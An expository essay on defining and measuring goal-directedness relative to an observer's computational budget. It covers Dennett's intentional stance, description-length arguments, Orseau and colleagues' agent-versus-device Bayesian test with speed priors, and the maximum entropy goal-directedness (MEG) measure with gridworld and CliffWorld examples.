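# Measuring goal-directedness relative to an observer's computational budget

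## Predicting a system by its goals, and what prediction costs

In the everyday sense, a system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts to obstacles on the way. A chess program tends towards checkmate, a thermostat towards a set temperature, and a hungry mouse towards cheese. Some people have tried to define this exactly by looking inside the system for a stored goal or a search over plans. Others call a system goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour better by assuming it has a goal than by using other methods. On this predictive view, goal-directedness depends on the observer and the observer's limits, since people and computers can do only so much calculation to make a prediction.

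### Three stances towards a chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the predictive view using a chess-playing computer and an opponent who wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the actual state of the hardware to work out which move the machine will print. This would work in principle, and only this stance can predict a breakdown, but there would be too many variables for any calculator to handle. From the *design stance*, the opponent ignores the hardware and follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent also ignores the program, ascribes to the machine a goal (checkmate) and some information (the position on the board), and predicts the most rational move given both.

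Dennett admits that predictions of this last kind are precarious. They fail when the program has a flaw, when the goal does not single out one best move, or when the opponent is a worse player than the machine. But the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, and treating them as rational players still worked. The method of prediction is the same whether or not the computer "really" has desires. Dennett concluded that something is an intentional system only relative to an observer and the methods that observer uses to predict it.

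Predicting a system by its goals does not require the concepts of belief and desire. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, imagine an "ultra-scientist" who lacks these concepts and reasons only about physical objects. In her experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops through one of two chutes, while a small blob sits on the floor below. In over 90% of trials, the blob ends up under the chute that the ball came through within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain top speed. She wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds, but she knows nothing about its mechanism, so she cannot calculate forwards from it. She can, however, draw the region that the blob can reach from its starting point in three seconds, and the region from which it can still reach the expected end point in the remaining two. The blob should be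 where the regions overlap, which is on the same side of the floor as the ball's chute. She uses the expected end point in the way that people ordinarily use a goal to predict behaviour.

The ultra-scientist lacks knowledge of the mechanism. An observer who has all the knowledge may still lack the time to use it.

### Patterns with errors in them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked what makes a pattern in behaviour real, and began with a simpler case, six printed frames of 900 dots each. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white along each row to form five black bars. Random noise then changed some of the dots, very few in one frame and so many in another that the bars disappeared. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame can be sent in far fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the few dots that depart from them.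 Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it. A pattern can therefore be real despite errors, but each error lengthens the description, until at some noise level listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the pattern saved.

Observers may reasonably choose different patterns in the same frame. Dennett's Jones bets on the plain bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because his simpler method lets him place more bets. The choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation an observer can do.

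Dennett's next example, John Conway's Game of Life, shows how much computation an observer can save by predicting a system from its goals. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule: a cell with exactly three live neighbours is on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. In principle, about 10¹³ of these cells could form a universal computer that runs a chess program. An observer can predict the grid cell by cell or, having guessed what it is, as a computer passing through machine states or a chess player looking for a good move. Dennett compares working out white's best move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. The cell-by-cell calculation takes something like 10¹⁸ updates for a single move.

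In this example, the goal doesn't make predictions more accurate. Cell-by-cell prediction never errs, whereas a prediction based on the goal can fail if the chess program blunders or stray debris wrecks the machine. Dennett accordingly ranks physical predictions above design predictions, and design predictions above intentional ones, but the more powerful predictions usually require more computation than the observer can manage. So a goal can shorten the description of a system or reduce the computation needed to predict it, and it may do one without the other.

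### Counting predictions in bits

Description length and predictive success are the same quantity. If a predictor gives probability *p* to what then happens, the *logarithmic loss* of that prediction is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 0 bits when *p* is 1, 1 bit when *p* is one half, and 2 bits when *p* is a quarter, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with 40 legal moves, someone who guesses evenly among them loses log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. Someone who narrows them down to four and guesses evenly among those loses 2 bits, which is 3.3 bits fewer, each time the machine plays one of the four. But if the machine plays one of the other 36, the loss is infinite, so a sensible predictor gives those moves some probability too. With 95% spread evenly over the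 four moves and 5% over the rest, the loss is 2.1 bits when the machine plays one of the four and 9.5 bits when it does not.

These losses are also message lengths. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows this with a race of eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Someone reporting many results can use the codeword 0 for the favourite, 10 for the next horse, 110 and 1110 for the two after that, and six-bit codewords for the last four. Each codeword is exactly as long as the logarithmic loss on that horse. The average length is 2 bits a race, whereas codewords of equal length would take 3. In general, by Kraft's inequality, codewords of lengths *l*₁, *l*₂, … such that none forms the beginning of another exist exactly when the sum of 2^(−*l*) over all the lengths is at most 1. Probabilities sum to 1,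 so lengths of −log₂ *p*, rounded up to whole bits where necessary, always satisfy this condition.

Assigning probabilities to the dots captures the pattern in Dennett's bars at noise levels where listing the exceptions does not. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so at 10% noise the list is already nearly as long as a record of the whole frame, yet Dennett shows bars that are plainly visible at 25%. At that level, a predictor who gives each dot a 75% chance of matching the bars needs 0.415 bits for each of the 675 dots that match and 2 bits for each of the 225 that don't. The total is about 730 bits, which is still shorter than the 900 bits needed to record every dot separately.

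### Goals and tables in a gridworld

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a world small enough to apply all this to goals. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons, one red, one green, one blue and one magenta. Its *policy* is the rule by which it acts: a function from everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each next action. A *utility function* scores histories with a number between 0 and 1, here 1 for reaching a particular balloon and 0 otherwise, and stands in for a goal. A *planner* is a procedure that takes a utility function *u* and a model of the world and returns the actions that serve *u*. It does so by computing, for each action *a* after a history *h*, the value

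$$V_u(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,u(hax)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}V_u(hax,a')\,\big],$$

where *x* is the next observation, *a′* the action after that, and γ a discount, less than 1, on what comes later. The planner picks an action of highest value.

An *agent model* predicts a system's behavior by running a planner on a supposed goal. Real systems don't always act optimally, so Orseau and colleagues let the agent take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. A *device model* maps inputs to outputs without using a goal. In the gridworld, it is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the kind of cell ahead (six kinds) and the last move (four moves). One such table amounts to "turn left at a wall, otherwise keep going". With 24 entries and four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ tables, so specifying one takes 48 bits, while specifying which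 balloon is the goal takes 2 bits.

A fair comparison has to count the length of the model's description as well as its errors. The *two-part code length* adds the two. Grünwald writes it as *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data with its help. The second term equals the total logarithmic loss, −log₂ *P*(*D*|*H*). The best hypothesis has the smallest sum.

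Suppose an observer watches two invented systems for 200 moves each. The seeker heads for the red balloon from various starting cells and slips on 10 moves. The best table predicts only 120 of its moves correctly, because the cell ahead seldom reveals where the balloon is. The wall-follower follows its table except for 10 slips, and the best-fitting balloon goal predicts only 100 of its moves correctly. We assume that each cell has one best move for each goal, and we ignore the few bits needed to state the slip rate.

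| Description | Seeker | Wall-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Move-by-move list | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Agent model (2 bits for the goal, plus errors) | 75 bits | 360 bits |
| Device model (48 bits for the table, plus errors) | 369 bits | 121 bits |

Using the goal to predict moves saves 294 bits for the seeker but adds 239 for the wall-follower. The seeker's figure somewhat overstates the agent model's advantage because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the map and the planner. A 300-bit planner would cancel the saving on a short run, but it only has to be described once. Over 2,000 moves with the same error rates, the saving grows to about 2,500 bits.

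Counting the bits needed to state the model also addresses an old worry about utility functions, that any behaviour maximises one of them. One such function assigns 1 to exactly the moves that the system made and 0 to all others. In general, though, stating that function takes as many bits as listing the moves. Where the behaviour is regular, as with the wall-follower, the function can be short, but only because it contains the short table, so the goal adds nothing. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone. Saying that it "wants" the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule and a goal describe it about equally simply.

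In the gridworld, unlike in the Game of Life, predicting by goals takes more computation than the alternative. The agent model of the seeker is short to state, but running it takes many more steps than using a table, which gives its prediction in one lookup. On a grid of a hundred cells, a simple planner that evaluates all four moves from every cell twenty times performs 8,000 evaluations before it predicts anything.

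### The shortest program, and the choice of language

The 48 bits for a table depend on a convention about how to encode it. A sender and receiver with a special codeword for "turn left at a wall, otherwise keep going" could convey it in 3 bits, and Grünwald warns that this freedom to choose the code puts the whole procedure in danger of becoming arbitrary. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that something like a neural network requires a further choice, because one has to round the parameters to some precision before stating them, and the rounding shifts the balance between model and errors.

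The most general convention counts any computer program as a description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. Ten thousand ones in a row have low complexity, and so do the first ten thousand digits of π, even though they look random. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that there are too few short programs for most strings to have one, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

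The definition seems to depend on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant *C* such that |*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C* for every string *x*. For example, putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for *x* produces a LISP program for *x*. This program is longer than the Java one by the length of the compiler, which does not depend on *x*. The same argument works in the other direction.

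*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting the constant for reasonable languages to be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique. The theorem is of little use for short strings. One can always build a contrived language in which a very short program stands for one chosen long string, and so, as *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) observes, give that string almost any complexity. A few hundred bits would also be enough to reverse both verdicts in the gridworld table. Claims about the complexity of behaviour are therefore reliable only when the record is long.

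No program can compute *K*, either. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. In practice, people use restricted description methods, such as tables or ordinary file compressors, which give an upper bound on *K*.

For goals, the more serious gap is that *K* ignores running time, though time-bounded versions don't. A general-purpose language can express planners, so a device description in that language may be a planner with a goal attached. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a constant to the description's length, namely the length of an interpreter. The seeker's lead grew over 2,000 moves only because the rules limited device models to small tables, a limit nature doesn't impose. But every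 real observer has limited computation. If the observer, which may be a program, has a *budget* of a fixed number of steps per prediction, some planners and some cell-by-cell simulations will need too many steps to run. Whether a goal helps prediction then depends on both the system and the budget, and with an unlimited budget it may not help at all. Can goal-directedness be defined as the predictive gain that a goal gives an observer with limited computation?

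## Agent or device: a Bayesian test and the speed prior

Orseau and colleagues built a test that comes close to this idea. An artificial observer sees a system's inputs and outputs, but not its internal workings, and calculates the probability that the system is an agent. In their view, the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can apply each kind of explanation.

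### Two mixtures

Rather than pick the best device and the best goal, the observer averages over all of them. Let *x* be the observations and *y* the moves in a record of *n* steps. Each device model *d* gives the moves a probability *d*(*y*|*x*), and the *device mixture* is the weighted average of these probabilities:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x).$$

The weights *w* add up to 1 and express how plausible the observer found each device beforehand. The mixture's probability is a weighted sum, which is at least as large as any of its terms, so its logarithmic loss exceeds that of any single device by at most −log *w*, where *w* is that device's weight. This penalty corresponds to the bits used to state a model in a two-part code.

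The *agent mixture*, *M_g*, is the same kind of average over goals. To find the probability that a goal *u* gives to the moves, the observer runs a planner on *u*, notes the best move at each step and counts how often the system made it. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, and the inverse problem is to work out the reward from the behaviour. The observer doesn't know the slip rate ε, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1. If there are four possible moves, one of them best at each step, and the system makes the best move *k* times out of *n*, the result is

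$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{n+1}\binom{n}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Orseau and colleagues give losses in *nats*, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is 1.44 bits. By this formula, the loss is 3.0 nats for 20 perfect moves and 10.5 for 20 moves with two slips. Guessing evenly among four options at each of the 20 moves would give a loss of 27.7.

The observer starts by giving each mixture a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then yields

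$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

The odds that the system is an agent are thus *M_g* to *M_d*. The logarithm of these odds is the device mixture's loss minus the agent mixture's loss, so a difference of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

### Six paths through a gridworld

In the gridworld with four balloons, each balloon is one possible goal, with a weight of one quarter. The device mixture covers every way of assigning probabilities to the four moves in each of the table's 24 contexts. If a context has come up *m* times, and move *i* has followed it *mᵢ* times, the mixture gives those moves the probability

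$$\frac{3!\;m_1!\,m_2!\,m_3!\,m_4!}{(m+3)!}.$$

The device mixture's log loss on the first move in a new context is 1.4 nats, the same as for an even guess. Over ten visits to a context with the same move each time, its total loss is 5.7 nats, against 13.9 for even guessing. Contexts that never come up add no loss, so on a short path the device mixture avoids most of the 48 bits needed to state a whole table.

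The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The table gives the losses for five of them, with the odds that follow.

| Path | Device loss (nats) | Agent loss (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
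| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

The circling result can be reconstructed by assuming that the circle passes through four contexts, six or seven times each. The formula then gives a loss of about 18 nats. Guessing evenly on all 25 moves would give a loss of 34.7 nats, and predicting the circle from a balloon goal does worse than that. For wall-following, the posterior and the losses that Orseau and colleagues report both favor the device, but the posterior implies a gap of 17.24 nats, while the losses differ by 25.46.

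The slow route gives the agent mixture a lead of 11.5 nats, compared with 6.9 for the straight route, even though the triangle took 66 moves where 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours. The posterior therefore measures how much evidence the record contains, not the degree of goal-directedness, since a long, inefficient route can provide more evidence than a short, optimal one.

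On the random path, both mixtures predict worse than uniform guessing, which would have a log loss of 138.6 nats. The test considers only agents and devices, so it returns a 92% probability that the system is a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls this test the closest earlier work to its own measure, which compares a goal with random choice rather than with a device.

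The verdict on the wall-following system is weaker than its odds suggest. Orseau and colleagues say that the system, which might be described as wanting to avoid walls, seems to lose its agency once someone states the simple rule behind it. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals tested, so the experiment shows only that the rule predicts the system's moves better than a desire for balloons does. A goal of avoiding walls would probably still predict less well than the rule, because it would often leave two or three moves equally good where the rule specifies one.

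The classification of the sixth path depends on which agents the observer considers. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An agent model with a single fixed goal has to treat much of this path as slips, and its loss is 92.14 nats, against 64.49 for the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent switch to another goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). The agent loss drops to 30.30 nats, which changes the classification from device to agent. For an agent that never switches, this change adds at most log(*t* + 1) to the loss, so it does little harm on other paths. It takes more computation, because the formula for averaging over slip rates no longer applies and the observer has to track 50 separate values of ε. An observer that had only enough compute for the simpler mixture would have classified the same path as a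 device's.

All this evidence comes from short paths in a small world with hand-picked goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, raise the first of these limits and try a comparison that is easier to estimate in larger settings. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from choosing a policy at random. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier on both kinds of policy. If the classifier assigns probability *q* to the policy having come from optimisation, the ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*). In random decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy made moves that left the state unchanged, which optimised policies tended to avoid. An important drawback is that, with a random policy as the baseline, the method no longer penalises a goal when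 a simple rule would predict the behaviour just as well.

### An interpreter among the devices

Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing the small tables with the most general device mixture, which includes every program that turns a history into probabilities for the next move. A program *d* that is *ℓ*(*d*) bits long gets weight 2^(−*ℓ*(*d*)). This is a version of the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, and a mixture built on it soon learns to predict any computable behaviour.

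But this mixture also contains the interpreter that turns any agent description into a device description. Suppose that the interpreter, with its map and planner, takes *c* bits. Followed by a goal *u* of *ℓ*(*u*) bits, it is a device of *c* + *ℓ*(*u*) bits that makes the same predictions as the agent model for *u*. If the agent mixture weights its goals by 2^(−*ℓ*(*u*)), adding up these devices gives

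$$M_d(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_u 2^{-(c+\ell(u))}\,\pi_u(y\mid x)\;=\;2^{-c}\,M_g(y\mid x).$$

The agent mixture can therefore never lead by more than *c* bits, however long the record and however purposeful the system. The observer can still be confident, since with an interpreter of 300 bits the odds for an agent can reach 2³⁰⁰ to 1. But the limit comes from the length of the planner in some programming language and has nothing to do with the system. In a language with a planner built in, *c* could be close to zero, and the probability that anything is an agent could then hardly rise above one half. In any language, the average lead per move approaches zero as the number of moves grows.

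### Charging for running time

One of Orseau and colleagues' examples suggests that the universal prior leaves out computation time. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But a universal prior also includes a device with a short description that encodes the rules of Go and searches for a winning move. It assigns this device a high prior probability even though an exhaustive search would never finish in practice.

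A *speed prior* lowers the weight of slow programs. Schmidhuber proposed the original one in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* as a prior over possible histories of the universe, assuming that whatever computes the universe has limited resources. Its defining postulate is that everything that takes longer than *t* steps to compute has a total probability of 1/*t*. Schmidhuber derived the prior from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, each program whose length *ℓ* is at most *i* bits runs for 2^(*i*−*ℓ*) steps, so each extra bit halves the time allowed. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 20, and so does a 15-bit program that needs 32 steps.

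Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a variant that makes the exchange between length and time explicit. It gives a string *x* the weight

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that print *x*, |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits, and *t*(*p*,*x*) is the number of steps it takes. A program thus costs |*p*| + log₂ *t* bits, one more for each doubling of its running time.

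Such a prior over devices penalizes the interpreter for all its planning, which raises the limit on the agent mixture's lead from *c* to roughly *c* + log₂ *t*. Orseau and colleagues write that this greatly weakens the interpreter argument. The size of the effect depends on the planner, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the time. The simple planner for a hundred-cell grid can perform its 8,000 evaluations once and then look up each move. Over 200 moves, it takes 8,200 steps and its penalty is 13.0 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for the 200 lookups of a simple table. The difference is 5.4 bits, and over 2,000 moves it falls to 2.3. A planner that tries every sequence of moves does four times as much work for each further move it looks ahead, which adds two bits each time, so the penalty for looking 50 moves ahead is 100 bits.

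A theorem by Filan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It applies to processes whose probabilities a program can estimate in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the record. For these processes, the expected log loss of predictions from their prior exceeds that of predictions from the true probabilities by at most an amount logarithmic in the length of the record. If the process is deterministic, the number of errors also grows only logarithmically. If the theorem carries over to systems with inputs, a device mixture with this prior will predict nearly as well as any agent model whose planner runs in polynomial time. The agent mixture's lead can keep growing under the speed prior, but only very slowly for these planners, whereas under the universal prior it stops growing.

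### When planning costs nothing

Penalizing only the devices for computation time creates the opposite problem. The agent model uses the Bellman equation, the recursive formula a planner solves to find the value of an action, but its prior accounts for the length of the goal and not the time needed to plan for it. Orseau and colleagues warn that if an observer can represent any device as an agent, everything may look like an agent.

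For deterministic systems, an observer can always do this with a utility function that rewards exactly the moves the system makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, pair this imitation goal with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, and argue that a preference for short descriptions does not exclude the pair. Describing a planner and goal that produce a policy also describes the policy, so the description cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The description of the imitation goal and its planner is within a constant of that length. Orseau and colleagues assume a nearly optimal planner, which rules out some other odd combinations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, such as a planner that ignores its goal. This assumption does not rule out the imitation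 goal, which a nearly optimal planner can still pursue.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result in a framework where the observer ascribes beliefs as well as goals to a system. For every deterministic policy, there is an imagined environment and a goal for which that policy is the only optimal one. In the simplest case, the system "believes" that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. They cite the Bayesian test of agents and devices as an approach that must overcome this challenge.

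Given a long enough record, every deterministic device counts as an agent, including the wall-follower. Ignoring slips, suppose that turning a device into an imitation goal takes *c′* bits. The total penalty is then *ℓ*(*d*) + log₂ *t* bits for the device description and *ℓ*(*d*) + *c′* bits for the agent description, because planning and evaluating the goal add nothing. The agent description has the smaller penalty once the device needs more than 2^*c′* steps, which is about a million when *c′* is 20 bits. A device needs at least one step for each move, so a long enough record always exceeds this threshold.

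Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalizing agents, for example by giving goals the weight 2^(−2*ℓ*(*u*)) instead of 2^(−*ℓ*(*u*)). The imitation goal is then penalized by 2*ℓ*(*d*) + 2*c′* bits and is favored only when log₂ *t* exceeds *ℓ*(*d*) + 2*c′*. For a 48-bit table and the same *c′*, the threshold rises from a million steps to about 3 × 10²⁶, which is finite but longer than any real record.

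Even so, the correction is hard to defend as a principle. It penalizes long goals, but the original problem was that planning time was ignored, and a goal's length has little to do with how long it takes to plan for. Winning at Go is a short goal, but no computer could work out perfect play. Visiting 40 particular cells of a hundred-cell grid in a given order is a long goal, about 266 bits, but very easy to plan for. The correction adds another 266 bits to the penalty for the grid goal and almost nothing to the penalty for winning at Go.

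The effect of the factor of 2 also depends on the speed prior. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weighting each program by 2^(−2|*p*|)/*t*, so it already doubles the penalty on length. If the observer uses that version for devices, doubling the penalty on goal length only makes the two length penalties equal. Planning time is still not penalized, so the imitation goal again gets more weight than the device once the device needs more than 2^(2*c′*) steps, or about a trillion in the example. With the newer variant, the same correction penalizes each bit of a goal twice as much as each bit of a device. Penalizing the planner's running time would address the problem directly.

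### A prior for a particular observer

Orseau and colleagues also mention, but don't develop, a prior that depends on the observer's background knowledge and computational limits. A speed prior makes slow programs less probable, but it doesn't depend on the observer in this way. Filan and colleagues prove that no program can approximate either version of the speed prior in polynomial time. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the symbol with the lower probability under the prior. The prior would then be wrong at every step, but both versions make few errors on sequences that can be generated in polynomial time. An observer that applies a speed prior in full therefore needs more time than many of the systems it is predicting.

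McGregor and colleagues also suspect that limited computation is key to distinguishing useful ascriptions of goals from empty ones. But their first steps toward this idea limit the agent. They ask, for example, which policy is best among those a system with little memory could follow. If the observer were limited instead, then in Go, perfect play would drop out of the agent mixture and exhaustive search out of the device mixture, because the observer could run neither. It would have to predict the player with a weaker planner that it could run.

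## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: how much better than chance a goal predicts

An observer can also measure how much better a goal predicts a system's moves than guessing uniformly at random does. MacDermott and colleagues developed this measure and called it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It needs no list of rival devices and no prior probabilities. It is measured in nats, whereas the Bayesian test gives the probability that the system is an agent.

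### The most random policy at each level of success

The observer first has to work out what behaviour a goal predicts, including the mistakes. Orseau and colleagues used the same slip rate for every kind of mistake. MacDermott and colleagues take, for each level of success that some policy could reach, the policy at that level with the highest *entropy*. Entropy is the expected log loss of someone who predicts the policy's moves using its exact probabilities.

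Maximum entropy goal-directedness uses the most random policy with a given success rate because any other would add an assumption that the goal doesn't justify. Suppose a mouse gets its cheese 80% of the time. It might always succeed when the cheese is on the left and only 60% of the time when it is on the right, but wanting cheese gives no reason to expect that difference. The most random policy with the same success rate gets the cheese 80% of the time on both sides.

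Let π be the system's policy, *U* a utility function, and Π the set of these most random policies, one for each attainable level of expected utility. If the system makes decisions *D*₁, *D*₂, … and decision *D_t* has *k_t* options, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{q\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\log q(D_t\mid o_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{k_t}\big)\Big],$$

where *o_t* is the information on which the system bases its decision. The formula subtracts the log loss of the best goal-based prediction from the log loss of even guessing.

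In the main example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and takes one step. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of expected utility has the *Boltzmann* form, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β, the *rationality parameter*, is zero, the policy chooses at random. When β is high, it nearly always picks the best option, and when β is negative, it favors worse options.

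If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = log 2, which gives that move a probability of 80%. Its expected log loss is 0.50 nats, against 0.69 for a coin flip, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, or one bit. A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, like a random mouse, so its MEG with respect to cheese is zero.

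*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a justification for the Boltzmann form besides the entropy argument. It derives the form from axioms about choice, including the condition that the relative probability of two options should not depend on which other options are available.

### Rescaling, bounds and deliberate failure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. Simpler methods lack this property. If an observer fixes β at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese has a log loss of 0.13 nats, but doubling the utilities lowers the loss to 0.018, although neither the mouse nor its preferences have changed. MEG avoids this because it uses the best β, which halves when the utilities double.

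The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident, and that missing the cheese every time is as unlikely to happen by accident as finding it every time. For readers who find this odd, they suggest making MEG negative whenever the system does worse than random play.

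MEG lies between zero and the sum of log *k_t* over all decisions. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one. If two of four moves are optimal at each step, even a perfect player scores only 0.69 nats a step out of a possible 1.39, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict which of the two it will choose. The limit grows with the number of decisions, so MEG partly measures the amount of evidence, as the Bayesian test did.

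If nothing the system does can affect the utility, its MEG is zero, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the most random one, which picks actions uniformly, predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. They object that a mouse in a grid without cheese gets the same score however it behaves, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no desire for cheese.

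When the goal is unknown, the observer can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen *target variables*. By a further theorem, a system that can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. So a system directed at something next week must also appear directed at something tomorrow. The observer doesn't have to wait until next week, but a high score for tomorrow's variable doesn't show whether the system cares about that variable for its own sake.

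### Finding the best rationality parameter

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on later moves, which may also be partly random. *Soft value iteration* takes account of this by working backwards from the last step. In state *s* at step *t*, move *d* has the value

$$Q_t(s,d)=\mathbb{E}\Big[U_t+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{d'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',d')}\Big],$$

where *s′* is the next state and *d′* the next move. The logarithm is a softened maximum. With *k* moves and a positive β, it exceeds the value of the best next move by at most (log *k*)/β, so for large β this becomes the calculation of an ordinary planner. The predicted probability of a move is proportional to exp(β*Q_t*).

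MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a *Markov decision process*, where the next state depends only on the current state and move, each level of success has exactly one most random policy, and it has this form. The observer therefore only has to search over one number, β. The algorithm starts with some β, runs soft value iteration, and compares the model's expected utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse, until the two match. This is gradient ascent on predictive accuracy, and any local maximum in β is also the global maximum. For a system that plays perfectly, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm only approaches the true value.

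A short calculation from the recursion shows how much depends on performance. When one adds up the log probabilities over a whole run, the softened values cancel from one step to the next, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log q_\beta(D_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\beta u-c(\beta),$$

where *u* is the system's expected utility and *c*(β) depends on the environment and the goal but not on the system. Two systems with the same expected utility therefore have the same MEG for that goal, however differently they move. For a known goal, MEG is a rescaled measure of performance that equals zero at the level of random play and rises on either side.

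A system that tries hard but performs badly will therefore score low. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for behavioural measures in general in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a scale from 0, for random performance, to 1, for the best the system could do with its own capabilities. On that scale, a system can be fully goal-directed at a task it often fails.

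### Slips and wider goals in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The goal square gives +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They calculated MEG for this known reward. They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, using a small neural network to assign a utility to each square.

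One experiment used policies that move at random with probability ε and otherwise make the best move. The other used optimal policies for goals one to four squares long. The table gives MEG in nats.

| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, 1-square goal | 37.8 | 34.3 |
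| Optimal, 2-square goal | 21.4 | 32.1 |
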